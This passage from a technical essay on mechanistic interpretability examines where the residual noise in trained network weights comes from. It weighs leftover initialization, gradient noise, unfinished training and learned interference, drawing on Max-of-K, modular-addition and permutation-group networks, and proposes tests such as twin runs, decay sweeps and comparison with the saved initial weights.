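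With small initial weights and a low ratio, the eigenvalues moved to those of the teacher, and the test loss fell as low as about $10^{-7}$. When the ratio was well above 1, the eigenvalues kept spreading apart, and the networks lost all trace of their initialization but never learned the task. With large initial weights and a low ratio, the neurons' outputs were stuck near their limits of −1 and 1, where changing the weights has almost no effect. Because the large initial weights had made most directions flat, these networks hardly learned either, and their final features still resembled the initial ones.

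In this experiment, noise strong enough to dominate the weights also prevented learning. If this holds elsewhere, gradient noise can't be the main component of a working network's weights in the directions that matter for its task, though it could still make up much of a small residue.

### Lowering the learning rate and averaging the weights

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end. In a steep direction, this reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of the learning rate. If the rate in the example falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the noise drops from 0.007 to 0.0007 within a few thousand steps. In the flat direction, the weight would need about ten million steps at the lower rate to lose two thirds of what remains of its initial value. The fraction of the initial value left is roughly $e^{-h\sum\alpha_t}$, so steps at a very low rate barely reduce it. Lowering the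 learning rate therefore reduces the noise in steep directions but leaves the weights almost fixed in flat ones, so any errors already accumulated there mostly remain.

Making the batch 100 times larger reduces the noise as much as dividing the learning rate by 100, but the initial value still shrinks at the original rate per step. However, each step requires 100 times as much computation.

Another common method is to average the weights over the last $N$ steps and use the average as the final network. *Statistical inference using SGD* (2017) explains its effect by rearranging the update rule. For a single weight, adding up $N$ updates and solving for the average $\bar w$ gives

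$$\bar w = -\frac{\bar\xi}{h} - \frac{w_{\text{end}}-w_{\text{start}}}{\alpha hN}$$

where $\bar\xi$ is the average batch error. If the window is long enough for the weight to fluctuate back and forth many times, the last term becomes negligible and the variance of the average is about $v/(|\mathcal{B}|Nh^2)$. Averaging over 1,000 steps reduces the noise in the steep direction from 0.007 to 0.001.

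In the flat direction, the weight barely changes over 1,000 steps, so its average is still about 0.27. Averaging removes fast fluctuations but keeps what remains of the initialization, so it is useful for testing where a residue came from. It doesn't remove the effects of unfinished learning. If the weights are still drifting at a constant speed, their average is roughly where they were half a window earlier.

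### Adam and language models

Nearly all of these results are for plain gradient descent, sometimes with momentum. Transformers are usually trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients, so weak noise in flat directions can move the weights much more than it would under plain gradient descent. If an entry's gradient is mostly noise, its random steps are about $\alpha$ in size even when the noise is tiny. Over $T$ steps, they add up to about $\alpha\sqrt{T}$ if nothing pulls the weight back.

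For the Max-of-K networks, assuming a learning rate of 0.001, that comes to about 0.055 after 3,000 steps. The entries of a 32 by 32 matrix are commonly initialized with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.18. On those assumptions, initialization contributes about ten times as much variance as gradient noise to a weight that the task hardly constrains. But even a small share of noise could contribute to the clustering at large numbers in the attention residue, which the initial weights alone can't explain.

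The balance could be very different in a large language model, because weight decay has time to erase the initial values. Random steps of size $\alpha$ and decay at a rate of $\alpha\lambda$ offset each other when the variance of the weights is $\alpha/(2\lambda)$. With an average learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.00005 and a weight decay setting $\lambda$ of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.016. Language models often start with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so by the time the initial bulk has decayed, gradient noise could have produced another of similar width. This is a rough upper estimate, since it treats the gradient as pure noise and ignores the fall in the learning rate at the end of training.

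Measurements on a very small language model are consistent with noise widening the bulk. In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer of about 210,000 parameters with AdamW in at least 50 runs and tracked its 64-by-16 attention matrices. The gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues matched the random-matrix prediction at the start, after 1,000 steps and after 5,000. But the whole distribution shifted towards larger values, and a tail containing 15% to 25% of it separated from the bulk.

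Aarts and colleagues fitted the Marchenko-Pastur law to the rest of the spectrum. Its variance parameter rose from 1/3 at initialization toward 1, by an amount that depended on the layer. If it tripled and the added variation was independent of the starting values, the initial weights would account for at most a third of the final bulk's variance. They suggest that random motion may have widened the bulk, but many weak learned patterns could also have widened it, and the fit doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

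*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar repulsion in larger models, up to a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Its evidence concerns the eigenvalues of a Gram matrix (a table of inner products) tracked during training. This evidence supports the description of how noise moves eigenvalues, but it doesn't measure how much of a finished model's weights is noise.

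## The view that the apparent noise was learned

Initial weights, memorized answers and batch errors are by-products of how training works, but random-looking weights could also be part of what the network learned. In one version of this idea, a network with too few dimensions for everything it has learned can't create the connections it needs without also creating useless ones. In the other, the random-looking weights do something useful that researchers haven't recognized yet.

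### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to pass three features through a layer that holds only two numbers, then recover each feature on the other side. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two. The strength of the connection from one feature to another's output is the overlap between their directions (the cosine of the angle), so the full set of connections is

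$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The task needs the ones, and the other six entries are interference that no choice of directions can remove. A matrix that passes through two numbers has at most two nonzero singular values, while the ideal matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has three. The squared errors of the nine entries must therefore add up to at least 1. Multiplying the matrix above by two thirds reaches this minimum, with an error of one third in every entry.

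The harm depends on how often the features occur together. If only the first is active, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero removes the interference. If two are active, their outputs fall to 0.5, and if all three are active, all three outputs cancel to zero. A network whose features rarely coincide can therefore store the third one with little error. With five features in the plane, at least two directions must be within 72 degrees of each other, so activating one also raises the other's output by at least about 0.31.

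Interference looks like noise in many dimensions. The overlap between two random directions in 256 dimensions is typically about 1/16 in size and is positive as often as negative, and the overlaps of many pairs follow a nearly normal distribution. A table of connections among 4,096 such features would contain a few strong entries among millions of random-looking ones. The table would still have structure, because the roughly one million numbers that specify the directions determine all 16.8 million entries.

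### Interference in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson, who reported the harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" in Transformer Circuits Thread, looked for interference throughout a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices together to get about 331 million "virtual weights", one for every pair of interpretable parts, such as an input token and an output token. Single neurons are hard to interpret, so they trained an auxiliary model with 4,096 features to imitate the nonlinear layer, and kept the imitation's errors as a separate correction.

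The "IN" connection came up in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict the final E. The direct route from the current token gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention route to "ely", and the nonlinear layer to "ATION". E ranks first overall because all three routes give it a fairly high score. Within the direct route, the largest virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions".

To find out which of these connections matter, Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that leads straight to an output token, it is

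$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the source (1 when the input token is present and 0 otherwise), $p$ is the probability the model gives to the output token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. Suppose a weight of 2 comes from an input token that makes up one in every 1,000 tokens. If the output token typically has a one in 10 chance when that input token appears, the effectiveness is 0.00018. If the chance is one in 100,000, the effectiveness is only 0.00000002, so a large weight can make almost no difference.

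Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. For the same kind of weight, the change at a single position is

$$\log\!\big(1-p(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{next}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{next}}$ is 1 if the output token really does come next and 0 otherwise. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, the second term is always zero there. The first term is negative for any positive weight, so removing the connection always lowers the loss. The effect is small, since this weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Those lead to plausible capital letters, with T first and E second.

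### How much of the model is interference

Most virtual weights have very little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised it by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the whole model improves on uniform guessing by about 4.9 nats.

In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and about 13% had no effect. The remaining two fifths did more harm than good on average, although many of these estimates were too close to zero for us to be sure of their sign. The total harm was about 8% of the total help.

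In another sample, the moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones, but the most effective were all helpful. We would expect training to produce this pattern, because the gradient against a harmful weight is stronger the more that weight affects the output.

Size was a much less reliable guide. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights lead to sensible Chinese continuations, but for another that responds mainly to the ends of French words, they lead to tokens in Arabic script. Large weights can also cancel out. One feature receives large inputs from a token's position by two routes, which add up to nearly the same amount wherever the token appears. Someone who looked at only one route would wrongly conclude that position strongly affects this feature.

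Tens of millions of virtual weights appear to help the model, so removing the interference would still leave too many connections to read. About 2.4% of the sampled weights provide 90% of the total help, but reaching 99% takes 13.6%. Turner and colleagues suspect that individual tokens and features are the wrong units for describing the model. For example, if the model has learned that word-ending fragments come before word-beginning ones, that single rule would appear as a huge number of small helpful weights between individual tokens. Some of the apparent clutter may therefore come from the choice of units, and a better description could greatly reduce it.

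### Whether crowding caused the harmful weights

Turner and colleagues define an interference weight as a connection that is irrelevant or harmful. They argue that crowding caused the one for "utions", because training the virtual weights directly would have given no reason to make that weight large. This is plausible, but there are other possible causes. They trained the model without weight decay, though they rescaled its weights to a fixed norm, and stopped after 11,933 steps, while the loss was still falling. Some harmful connections could be left over from the random initial weights, and further training might have corrected others. Training the same model for longer would show how many harmful connections remain.

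These results are also hard to apply to the residue of a single weight matrix. A virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so no edit to the original parameters removes just one virtual weight. Changing a single entry of an embedding matrix changes thousands of them.

They are more relevant to the attention residue in the Max-of-K networks, which is also a product of several matrices. Those networks store 64 numbers in lists of 32 values and use the same embedding for attention and copying. Some of what the copying path needs could leak into the attention scores and look like noise there. Training a network with separate embeddings for the two paths would test this, since the leak should then disappear.

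### Conflicting demands and frustration

Crowding might also scatter the raw weights. In physics, a system is frustrated when no arrangement of its parts can minimize the energy of every interaction at once. An example is three magnets at the corners of a triangle, each pointing up or down, where any two have less energy if they point in opposite directions. At most two of the three pairs can be opposite, and six of the eight possible arrangements reach this lowest energy. A large triangular lattice of such magnets has an enormous number of lowest-energy arrangements, most with no regular pattern.

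Something similar happens when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, because every pair of features should be perpendicular but they can't all be. Informal experiments from January 2026 suggest that this conflict creates noise that even unlimited data can't remove. Each network receives a list in which two or three entries are 1 and the rest are 0, with small random errors added throughout, and has to return the clean list. The task comes from earlier theoretical work on computation in superposition (the use of more features than dimensions), which used a hand-built two-layer network to show that interference could stay small enough. That work did not examine what a trained network would do.

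A network with 3,072 inputs and only 1,024 hidden units was trained on effectively unlimited data. Each of its input weights ended up near 0 or ±1.5, with some scatter around those values, and the arrangement of zeros and nonzeros looked random. A comparison network had the same total number of weights but more hidden units than inputs. Its weights took just five distinct values, with almost no scatter.

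The proposed explanation is that many arrangements of features are about equally good, and training reaches one of them. Each feature then overlaps with a different, irregular set of other features, and each weight shifts slightly to compensate. The comparison supports this because we would expect unfinished training to scatter the weights of both networks. The initial weights presumably influence which arrangement a network reaches, as they do when two neurons could each learn either of two functions.

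But the scatter has structure. Each arrangement of negative, zero and positive weights usually has a single best set of exact weights, so anyone who knows the arrangement can in principle calculate the scatter by minimizing the loss. Recording the arrangement takes at most 1.6 bits per weight, while an ordinary stored weight takes 16 or 32. The arrangement is more plausibly structureless, since it resembles one drawn at random.

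The networks also had an unusual nonlinearity and loss, chosen to make the theory easier, and more conventional choices gave messier results. The theory predicted normally distributed scatter around each value, but even in the simpler case the outer clusters seemed to contain two kinds of weights, so the theory probably misses some structure.

### The second frequencies in modular addition

The best evidence for unrecognized structure comes from cases where researchers later explained part of a network that they had previously left out. Yip and colleagues did this for networks that add modulo 59. These networks have fixed attention, so they simply average the waves that represent the two inputs. With $w = 2\pi k/59$ for frequency $k$, the average of the two cosines is

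$$\tfrac12\big(\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)\big) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w}{2}(a-b)\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)\big)$$

The nonlinear layer then has to double the frequency, turning a wave in half the sum into a wave in the sum. The phase of each neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the phase $\phi$ of its input, so adding up the neurons approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

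ReLU is the nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero, and the right-hand side is highest when $c$ is the correct answer.

This method has a weakness because the absolute value of the first factor in the average, $|\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a-b))|$, still multiplies the result. For frequency 12 and two numbers that differ by 27, this value is about 0.03, so that frequency contributes almost nothing to the answer.

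In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the outputs didn't have this weakness to the extent that the explanation implied. A formula that included the factor explained 86% of the variance of the outputs, while one without it explained 98%. The difference came from the second-strongest frequency in each neuron, which is much weaker than the main one. In about 84% of neurons across 151 networks, it was double the main frequency. Its phase also followed a rule, being about twice the main phase plus half a turn. The second frequency adds a term proportional to

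$$-\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

which favours the right answer most strongly when the main term vanishes.

Leftover initialization or gradient noise wouldn't produce such a consistent relationship, so this part of the residue must have been learned. But in the same network, the third-strongest frequencies followed a similar rule in only one special case, and the fourth-strongest showed no pattern.

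The new explanation also gave a tighter bound on the layer's error. Without it, proving a bound meant either running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs or accepting a relative error of 100%, the error from replacing the layer's contribution with zero. Treating the neurons as rectangles under a curve gave bounds of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, in time proportional to the number of neurons. The actual error was 3% to 5%.

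The bounds are 11 to 16 times too high because the proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible under every rectangle and that the resulting errors never cancel. Uneven rectangles make this worse. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The two numbers are close, as they would be if the phases were independent random points on a circle. The explanation therefore finds a rule for one part of the residue but leaves random-looking spacing, which could easily come from the initial weights.

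The proof doesn't use the discovery about second frequencies, and it leaves out several smaller terms. It therefore bounds the error of the main approximation but doesn't guarantee the network's accuracy.

### A better explanation of rearrangements

A better explanation made a much bigger difference for networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues had found that these networks represent rearrangements as matrices, but hadn't explained how the neurons multiply those matrices. Stander and colleagues later proposed a different method, in which each neuron responds in roughly the same way to all rearrangements that send a particular object to a particular place.

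*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both descriptions were accurate for individual neurons, but neither specified how the neurons work together. Many sets of weights would fit the second description, including some that give wrong answers.

The missing structure is geometric. In four dimensions, five points can all be the same distance apart, like the four corners of a tetrahedron in three. Every rearrangement of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges these five corners in the same way. Each neuron uses an ordered pair of corners, $b$ and $b'$, and a complete set of neurons covers all 25 pairs. Given the two rearrangements $x$ and $y$, the network's score for a possible answer $z$ is

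$$-\sum_{b,b'} b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a - a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\big]$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the 4 by 4 matrix for rearrangement $x$, and $a$ is a direction that all the neurons share. A network usually contains several sets of neurons like this and adds up their scores.

Relabelling the corners simplifies the formula. Let $g$ be the rearrangement that separates $z$ from the correct answer. If the corners are one unit from the centre, any two of them have an overlap of −1/4. Each pair then contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}[a^{\top}(b-b')]$, multiplied by −1 if $g$ moves $b'$ to $b$ and by 1/4 otherwise. For the correct answer, $g$ moves nothing, so the −1 applies only when $b$ and $b'$ are the same corner, where the ReLU is zero. For a wrong answer, $g$ moves some corners, and at least one of those moves contributes a negative term as long as the corners have different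 positions along $a$.

This explanation also solved the puzzle of why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional ways to represent these rearrangements far more often than the other. The common one needs 25 neurons for a full set, while the rare one needs at least 100.

It shortened the proofs too. The relabelled formula depends only on $g$, so an idealized network that follows it exactly has the same lead for the correct answer on all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and running it once is enough to find that lead. Wu and colleagues then bounded how far the real network's outputs could be from the idealized ones, and counted an input as correct only if the lead was larger. They applied this proof, brute force and a proof based on Stander and colleagues' explanation to sets of networks trained on this task:

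| Basis of the proof | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Stander and colleagues' explanation | 0% | |
| Corners, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Corners, the 55 networks that fit | 91.7% | |

So when a network fitted the explanation, what was left over usually weakened the guarantee only a little. The other 45 networks contributed almost nothing to the average, and inspection showed that they worked differently. In some, the neurons didn't share a single direction $a$, and in others, some pairs of corners were missing. The proof's failure on these networks was a correct sign that the researchers hadn't understood them.

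The older explanations had not revealed this gap, because all the networks Wu and colleagues examined fitted both of them. Experiments had not revealed it either. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by altering networks in several ways, such as swapping the two inputs' embeddings or replacing the ReLU with an absolute value. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Accuracy and loss changed in the same directions as before, even though 53 is prime and the numbers therefore can't be grouped in the way the account requires.

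The 0% for Stander and colleagues' explanation is weaker evidence than the 91.7% for the new one, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their choices may have been too pessimistic.

Modular addition and combining rearrangements are exact mathematical tasks, where researchers had good reason to expect a neat rule. Ordinary text has many exceptions that follow no such rule, so the residue in a language model may be much harder to explain, even where the model learned it. Researchers are also more likely to publish a pattern than a failed search for one, so the published cases probably overstate how often the residue has structure.

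## How the sources can be told apart

All four sources can produce small, irregular values, so we can seldom tell where residual noise came from by looking only at the final weights. Comparing a network with its initial weights, or retraining it with one setting changed, is more useful because the results should differ more clearly from source to source.

| Test | Leftover initialization | Unfinished cleanup | Gradient noise | Learned structure |
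|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the saved initial weights | Strong match | Weak match | No match | Weak match or none |
| Train for longer | Shrinks as fast as decay predicts, or stays if there is no decay | Shrinks until the gradient balances decay | Levels off in steep directions, grows in flat ones | Stays |
| Increase weight decay | Shrinks by a predictable factor | Disappears sooner | Shrinks in flat directions | Changes little until the network performs worse |
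| Use larger batches for the same number of steps | No change | Little change | Shrinks under plain gradient descent | Little change |
| Lower the learning rate and take proportionally more steps | No change | Little change | Shrinks | Little change |
| Train again from the same initial weights with a different data order | Same residue | Mostly the same residue | Different residue | Same residue if both runs reach the same solution |

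The table describes each source acting alone. A real residue probably has several sources and would give intermediate results, so a test is more useful if it can also estimate how much each source contributes.

### Comparing the residue with the initial weights

The most direct test needs a copy of $W_0$, which rerunning the program with the same seed and software will usually recreate. The slope of the residue $R$ against the initial weights is

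$$b = \frac{\sum_{ij}R_{ij}\,(W_0)_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(W_0)_{ij}^2}$$

If the residue $R$ consists of $\rho W_0$ plus something unrelated to $W_0$, $b$ will be close to the retention factor $\rho$, and the squared correlation between $R$ and $W_0$ will give the share of the residue's squared norm that comes from the initial values. For the toy matrix, $b$ is exactly 0.2.

A slope below $\rho$ suggests that the gradient removed some of the initial values. A slope above $\rho$ can't come from leftover values alone, because decay leaves at most $\rho$. The most likely cause is that training amplified some of them, as in the account by He and colleagues, where the frequency that starts out strongest in a neuron comes to dominate it. Those weights resemble their initial values even though training produced nearly all of their size. We expect this growth in only a few directions, while leftover initialization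 should be spread over every direction that the task doesn't affect.

A correlation still doesn't show what would have happened if the initial weights had been different. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) addresses this for small networks using the training Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the effect of a tiny change in each initial weight on each final weight. For a single weight with curvature $h$, the derivative is $(1-\alpha h)^T$. In the earlier example, after 10,000 steps, it is practically 0 in the steep direction and about 0.9 in the flat one.

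In the networks the paper examines, the singular values of this table are close to 1 in many directions, so training passes changes in the initial weights along those directions through almost unaltered. The paper calls this set of directions the bulk, which is a different use of the word from the bulk of singular values in a weight matrix. Networks trained from independent seeds had much more similar bulks than chance would produce, and changing the training labels made little difference. The directions in which initial values survive therefore seem to depend mostly on what the runs had in common, such as the architecture and the inputs, although the values themselves still differ from seed to seed. The table has one entry for every pair of an initial weight and a final weight, so computing it in full is practical only for small networks.

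Traces of the seed in a network's outputs are weaker evidence about its weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a language model's random initial weights make it favour particular tokens, and that these preferences stay detectable throughout training. The method averages a model's output vector over many inputs, finds the dimensions the model favours most, and uses a statistical test to compare them between two models. The paper proposes using this fingerprint to trace which model another was trained from. But the fingerprint doesn't show that any of the residue is leftover initialization, because the learned weights may preserve the preferences after the initial values have decayed, just as a neuron can keep a role that its starting values determined.

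### Training with more decay or for longer

With the training settings of the Max-of-K networks, raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.24 should halve what remains of the initial weights after 3,000 steps. Learned patterns that the gradient keeps restoring should shrink less.

Stronger decay also changes what the network learns, speeds up any cleanup and limits how far gradient noise can accumulate. A single halving of the residue under stronger decay is therefore only modest evidence that the residue is left over from initialization. Testing several decay settings would be better, because leftover initialization must scale as $e^{-\lambda\sum\alpha_t}$ at all of them.

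The effect of longer training is harder to interpret. Suppose the initial weights of a Max-of-K network had a standard deviation of 0.14, and consider a weight that the task doesn't constrain. Training for 30,000 steps instead of 3,000 would reduce the typical size of the contribution from initialization from about 0.137 to 0.105. But the contribution from AdamW's random steps could grow from about 0.055 to 0.15 if the weight's gradient were pure noise. The total residue would then be larger after longer training, even though less of it came from initialization.

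Das and colleagues measured how quickly image classifiers forget the scale of their initial weights by estimating, at every epoch, how steeply validation accuracy depended on that scale. Networks with different batch sizes followed different curves when plotted against the number of epochs. The curves roughly coincided when plotted against the sum of $\alpha^2/|\mathcal{B}|$ over all steps for SGD, and against the sum of $\alpha$ for Adam. This result concerns accuracy rather than the weights, but the same idea would work for a residue. If the residue left by AdamW training is leftover initialization, its size should depend on $\lambda\sum\alpha_t$, regardless of how the learning rate, decay setting and number of steps combine to give that total.

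A more specific test for unfinished cleanup is to retrain from the same initial weights on a different random selection of examples. Memorized answers should change with the selection, but leftover initialization shouldn't. In modular addition, a new selection might also lead the network to use different frequencies, so researchers would need to subtract each network's general method before comparing what remains.

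### Changing the amount of gradient noise

Researchers can test for gradient noise by increasing the batch size, but they often keep the number of epochs fixed, so a larger batch also means fewer steps. Going from 16 to 256 examples per batch cuts the number of steps by a factor of 16. At the same learning rate, that divides the exponent in the retention factor by 16 and leaves more of the task unlearned. The residue could then grow even though there is less gradient noise.

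Das and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed in their experiments. Under Adam, the effect of the initial scale on test accuracy rose from 1.6 percentage points at a batch size of 16 to 5.3 at 256, possibly at least in part because larger batches meant fewer steps. Keeping the number of steps fixed avoids this problem, but each step with a larger batch needs more data and computation.

Under AdamW the test can fail even with the number of steps fixed, because steps that are almost entirely noise stay about $\alpha$ in size whatever the batch size. A researcher who saw no change in the residue from those steps might wrongly conclude that it didn't come from gradient noise.

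A better test is to divide the learning rate by ten and train for ten times as many steps. The sum of the learning rates stays the same, so decay removes the same fraction of the initial weights, and the network should learn about as much as before. The variance of the noise falls by a factor of ten under plain gradient descent, and also under AdamW, since $\alpha^2T$ falls by the same factor. If nothing else has changed, the residue's squared norm drops by nine tenths of the original noise contribution. With a fixed training set, though, training also repeats each example ten times as often, which could encourage memorization. Networks trained on newly drawn sequences, such as the Max-of-K transformers, don't have this problem.

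### Twin runs

Gradient noise also depends on the order of the data, so another way to measure it is to train two networks from the same initial weights and shuffle their data differently. Each residue then has a shared part $S$ and a part $N$ that depends on the order:

$$R_1 = S + N_1, \qquad R_2 = S + N_2$$

If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are unrelated and about equally large, then

$$\lVert R_1-R_2\rVert_F^2 \approx 2\lVert N\rVert_F^2$$

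If the residues from twin runs each have a norm of 4.4 and differ by a matrix with a norm of 1.8, data order accounts for about 8% of each residue's squared norm. The other 92% could be leftover initialization, memorized answers or learned structure, and the twin runs alone can't separate these.

The main complication is that small differences early in training can lead the two runs to different solutions, in which case $N$ would include learned weights. Researchers can reduce this risk by starting both runs from the same checkpoint partway through training, but any noise from before the checkpoint will count as shared.

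*Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) compares the final weights of paired runs in very small models. For a linear model, it subtracts the optimal weights $\theta$ from the trained weights to get a residue for each run. The two models in each pair started from different initial weights, but their final weights almost matched. Without shuffling, their residues also pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of almost 1. With maximum shuffling, the cosine was only 0.191, so about four fifths of the squared norm of these residues depended on the order of the data. The initial weights can't explain much of the residue here, because they differed even in the pairs whose residues almost matched.

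In nonlinear models with a single activation unit, pairs that started from different weights sometimes ended up with weights of opposite sign but little noise. This never happened in pairs that started from identical weights, even with the most aggressive shuffling. Someone who compared only runs from different seeds might mistake this sign reversal for a lot of noise. With two ReLU units, the paired models differed more clearly, and more shuffling increased the difference. These models are far smaller than a transformer, so their proportions may not hold for one.

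Comparing weights entry by entry can miss learned structure, because two networks can follow the same rule with different neurons. A better test is whether the rule recurs across networks, as the link between main and secondary frequencies did in the networks Yip and colleagues studied. Failing to find a recurring rule is weaker evidence for noise than finding one is for structure, since researchers may not have thought of the right rule.

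### Checking the Max-of-K residue

The norms that Gross and colleagues published allow a rough check on the Max-of-K residues without any retraining. The comparison below is original arithmetic based on their averages over 151 networks, not a result from their paper. An $n \times m$ matrix with Frobenius norm $F$ has a typical entry size of $s = F/\sqrt{nm}$. If its entries are independent, its top singular value should be close to the upper edge of the Marchenko-Pastur range:

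$$s\,(\sqrt n+\sqrt m)$$

| Residue | Shape | Frobenius norm | Entry size | Top singular value if independent | Actual top singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 32 × 32 | 4.43 | 0.138 | 1.57 | 1.525 |
| Key | 32 × 32 | 4.36 | 0.136 | 1.54 | 1.513 |
| Embedding, query side | 64 × 32 | 9.92 | 0.219 | 2.99 | 3.79 |
| Embedding, key side | 64 × 32 | 9.85 | 0.218 | 2.97 | 3.78 |

The query and key residues look like matrices of independent random numbers, unlike the embedding residues. In matrices this small, the top singular value usually falls slightly inside the edge. For the query residue, the standard correction for finite size gives an average of about 1.49, with a standard deviation of 0.065 between random draws, compared with 0.067 between the actual networks. For the embedding residue on the query side, the corrected average is 2.89 with a standard deviation of about 0.10,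 and the actual value is roughly nine standard deviations above that average.

These reference values need adjusting because the researchers had already removed the leading components from each matrix. After the adjustment, the expected value for the query residue is about 1.52 if the removed component was a strong learned pattern, or 1.47 if it was the largest piece of noise, and both are close to 1.525. The expected value for the embedding residue rises to at most about 2.96, still well below 3.79.

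The structure in the embeddings could come from copying, which requires the network to tell all 64 numbers apart. It might also explain why the network's largest attention error was about 1.4 times what Gross and colleagues got from random replacements. Shuffling the entries would reduce the top singular value of each of the two embedding residues by a factor of about 1.3, for a combined factor of about 1.7. So the larger error may not require any structure in the query and key residues.

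The check also doesn't prove that they have none, because a learned pattern in the query residue would stand out only if its own singular value exceeded about 0.78. The spectrum can't distinguish leftover initialization from accumulated gradient noise either.

The size of the entries helps to tell those two apart. Gross and colleagues list TransformerLens, a library for building and studying transformers, among their software. Its documentation for *HookedTransformerConfig* lists the default standard deviation of the initial weights as 0.8 divided by the square root of the network's width. For a width of 32, that is 0.141, which decay would reduce to 0.137 by the end of training. The query and key residues have entry sizes of 0.138 and 0.136, or about 0.143 and 0.141 after allowing for the removed component. These are slightly above 0.137, which leaves a little room for changes made during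 training.

If the networks used this default, leftover initialization is easily the best explanation for the query and key residues. Gradient noise alone would probably be too small, since AdamW's random steps would add up to only about 0.055. The other common scale, $1/\sqrt{32}$ or about 0.18, fits much worse because it would give the query residue a norm of about 5.3 instead of 4.43.

The embedding residues are too large to come from the initial weights alone. Initial weights of size 0.137 would supply only about 39% of the residues' squared norm, so training must have produced much of the rest. The residues' high top singular values are consistent with this, but the two pieces of evidence aren't fully independent because both use the same Frobenius norms.

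Comparing the residues with the actual initial weights would be a much stronger test. It would also be easy, because Gross and colleagues published their code and the random seed of the network they examined most closely, and training each network takes less than an hour on a single processor core. If the default scale is right and training added only unrelated changes, the correlation with the initial weights should be above 0.9 for the query residue and about 0.6 for the embedding residue. Unrelated matrices of these sizes typically have correlations of about 0.03 or less. A correlation near zero for the query residue would rule out leftover initialization as its source, even if the sizes match well.

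## Whether the residue affects what the network does

Even if a comparison with the saved initial weights confirmed that the query and key residues of the Max-of-K networks are left over from initialization, we wouldn't know whether the networks need them. The direct way to find out is to set the residues to zero and run the networks again, but the answer depends on what we measure and which inputs we use.

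Call a residue $R$ inert if removing it changes a stated measure by less than a stated amount on a stated set of inputs:

$$\big|M_D(W-R) - M_D(W)\big| < \varepsilon$$

Here $M_D$ is the measure, such as accuracy or average loss, on the inputs $D$, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. An improvement counts as a change. Removing the non-key frequencies from a modular-addition network cut its test loss by 70% but barely changed the probability of the right answer, so whether that residue was inert depends on the measure.

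### Inert on average, decisive on a few inputs

Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and its loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the lead of the right answer over the wrong one. The explained part of the network gives a lead of 5 on ordinary inputs, but −2 on one input in 10,000, so it answers those rare inputs wrongly. The residue contains a weight of 1 that multiplies a feature whose value is 4 on the rare inputs and 0 on all others. This raises the lead on the rare inputs to 2, so the full network answers them correctly.

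Removing the residue raises the loss on the rare inputs from 0.13 to 2.13 and reduces accuracy on them from 100% to zero. Across all inputs, the average loss rises by only 0.0002 and accuracy falls from 100% to 99.99%, so someone who tested the edited network on 1,000 random inputs would have a 90% chance of seeing no change in its answers. In general, if removal changes no answers on $N$ random test inputs, it could still change up to about $3/N$ of all answers (at 95% confidence). With 10,000 test inputs, that is about three answers in every 10,000.

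*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* gives a condition for individual inputs. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that enters the layer, and let $L$ be a bound on how much the later layers can amplify a change. Removing $R$ then shifts each of the network's outputs by at most

$$\eta = L\,\max_i |(Rx)_i|$$

The answer can change only if the lead is $2\eta$ or less, because the right output may fall by $\eta$ while a wrong one rises by $\eta$. The paper doesn't estimate $L$ for modern transformers, so the condition rarely proves that a residue is inert. It does suggest looking for exceptions among inputs with a small lead or an unusually large $Rx$.

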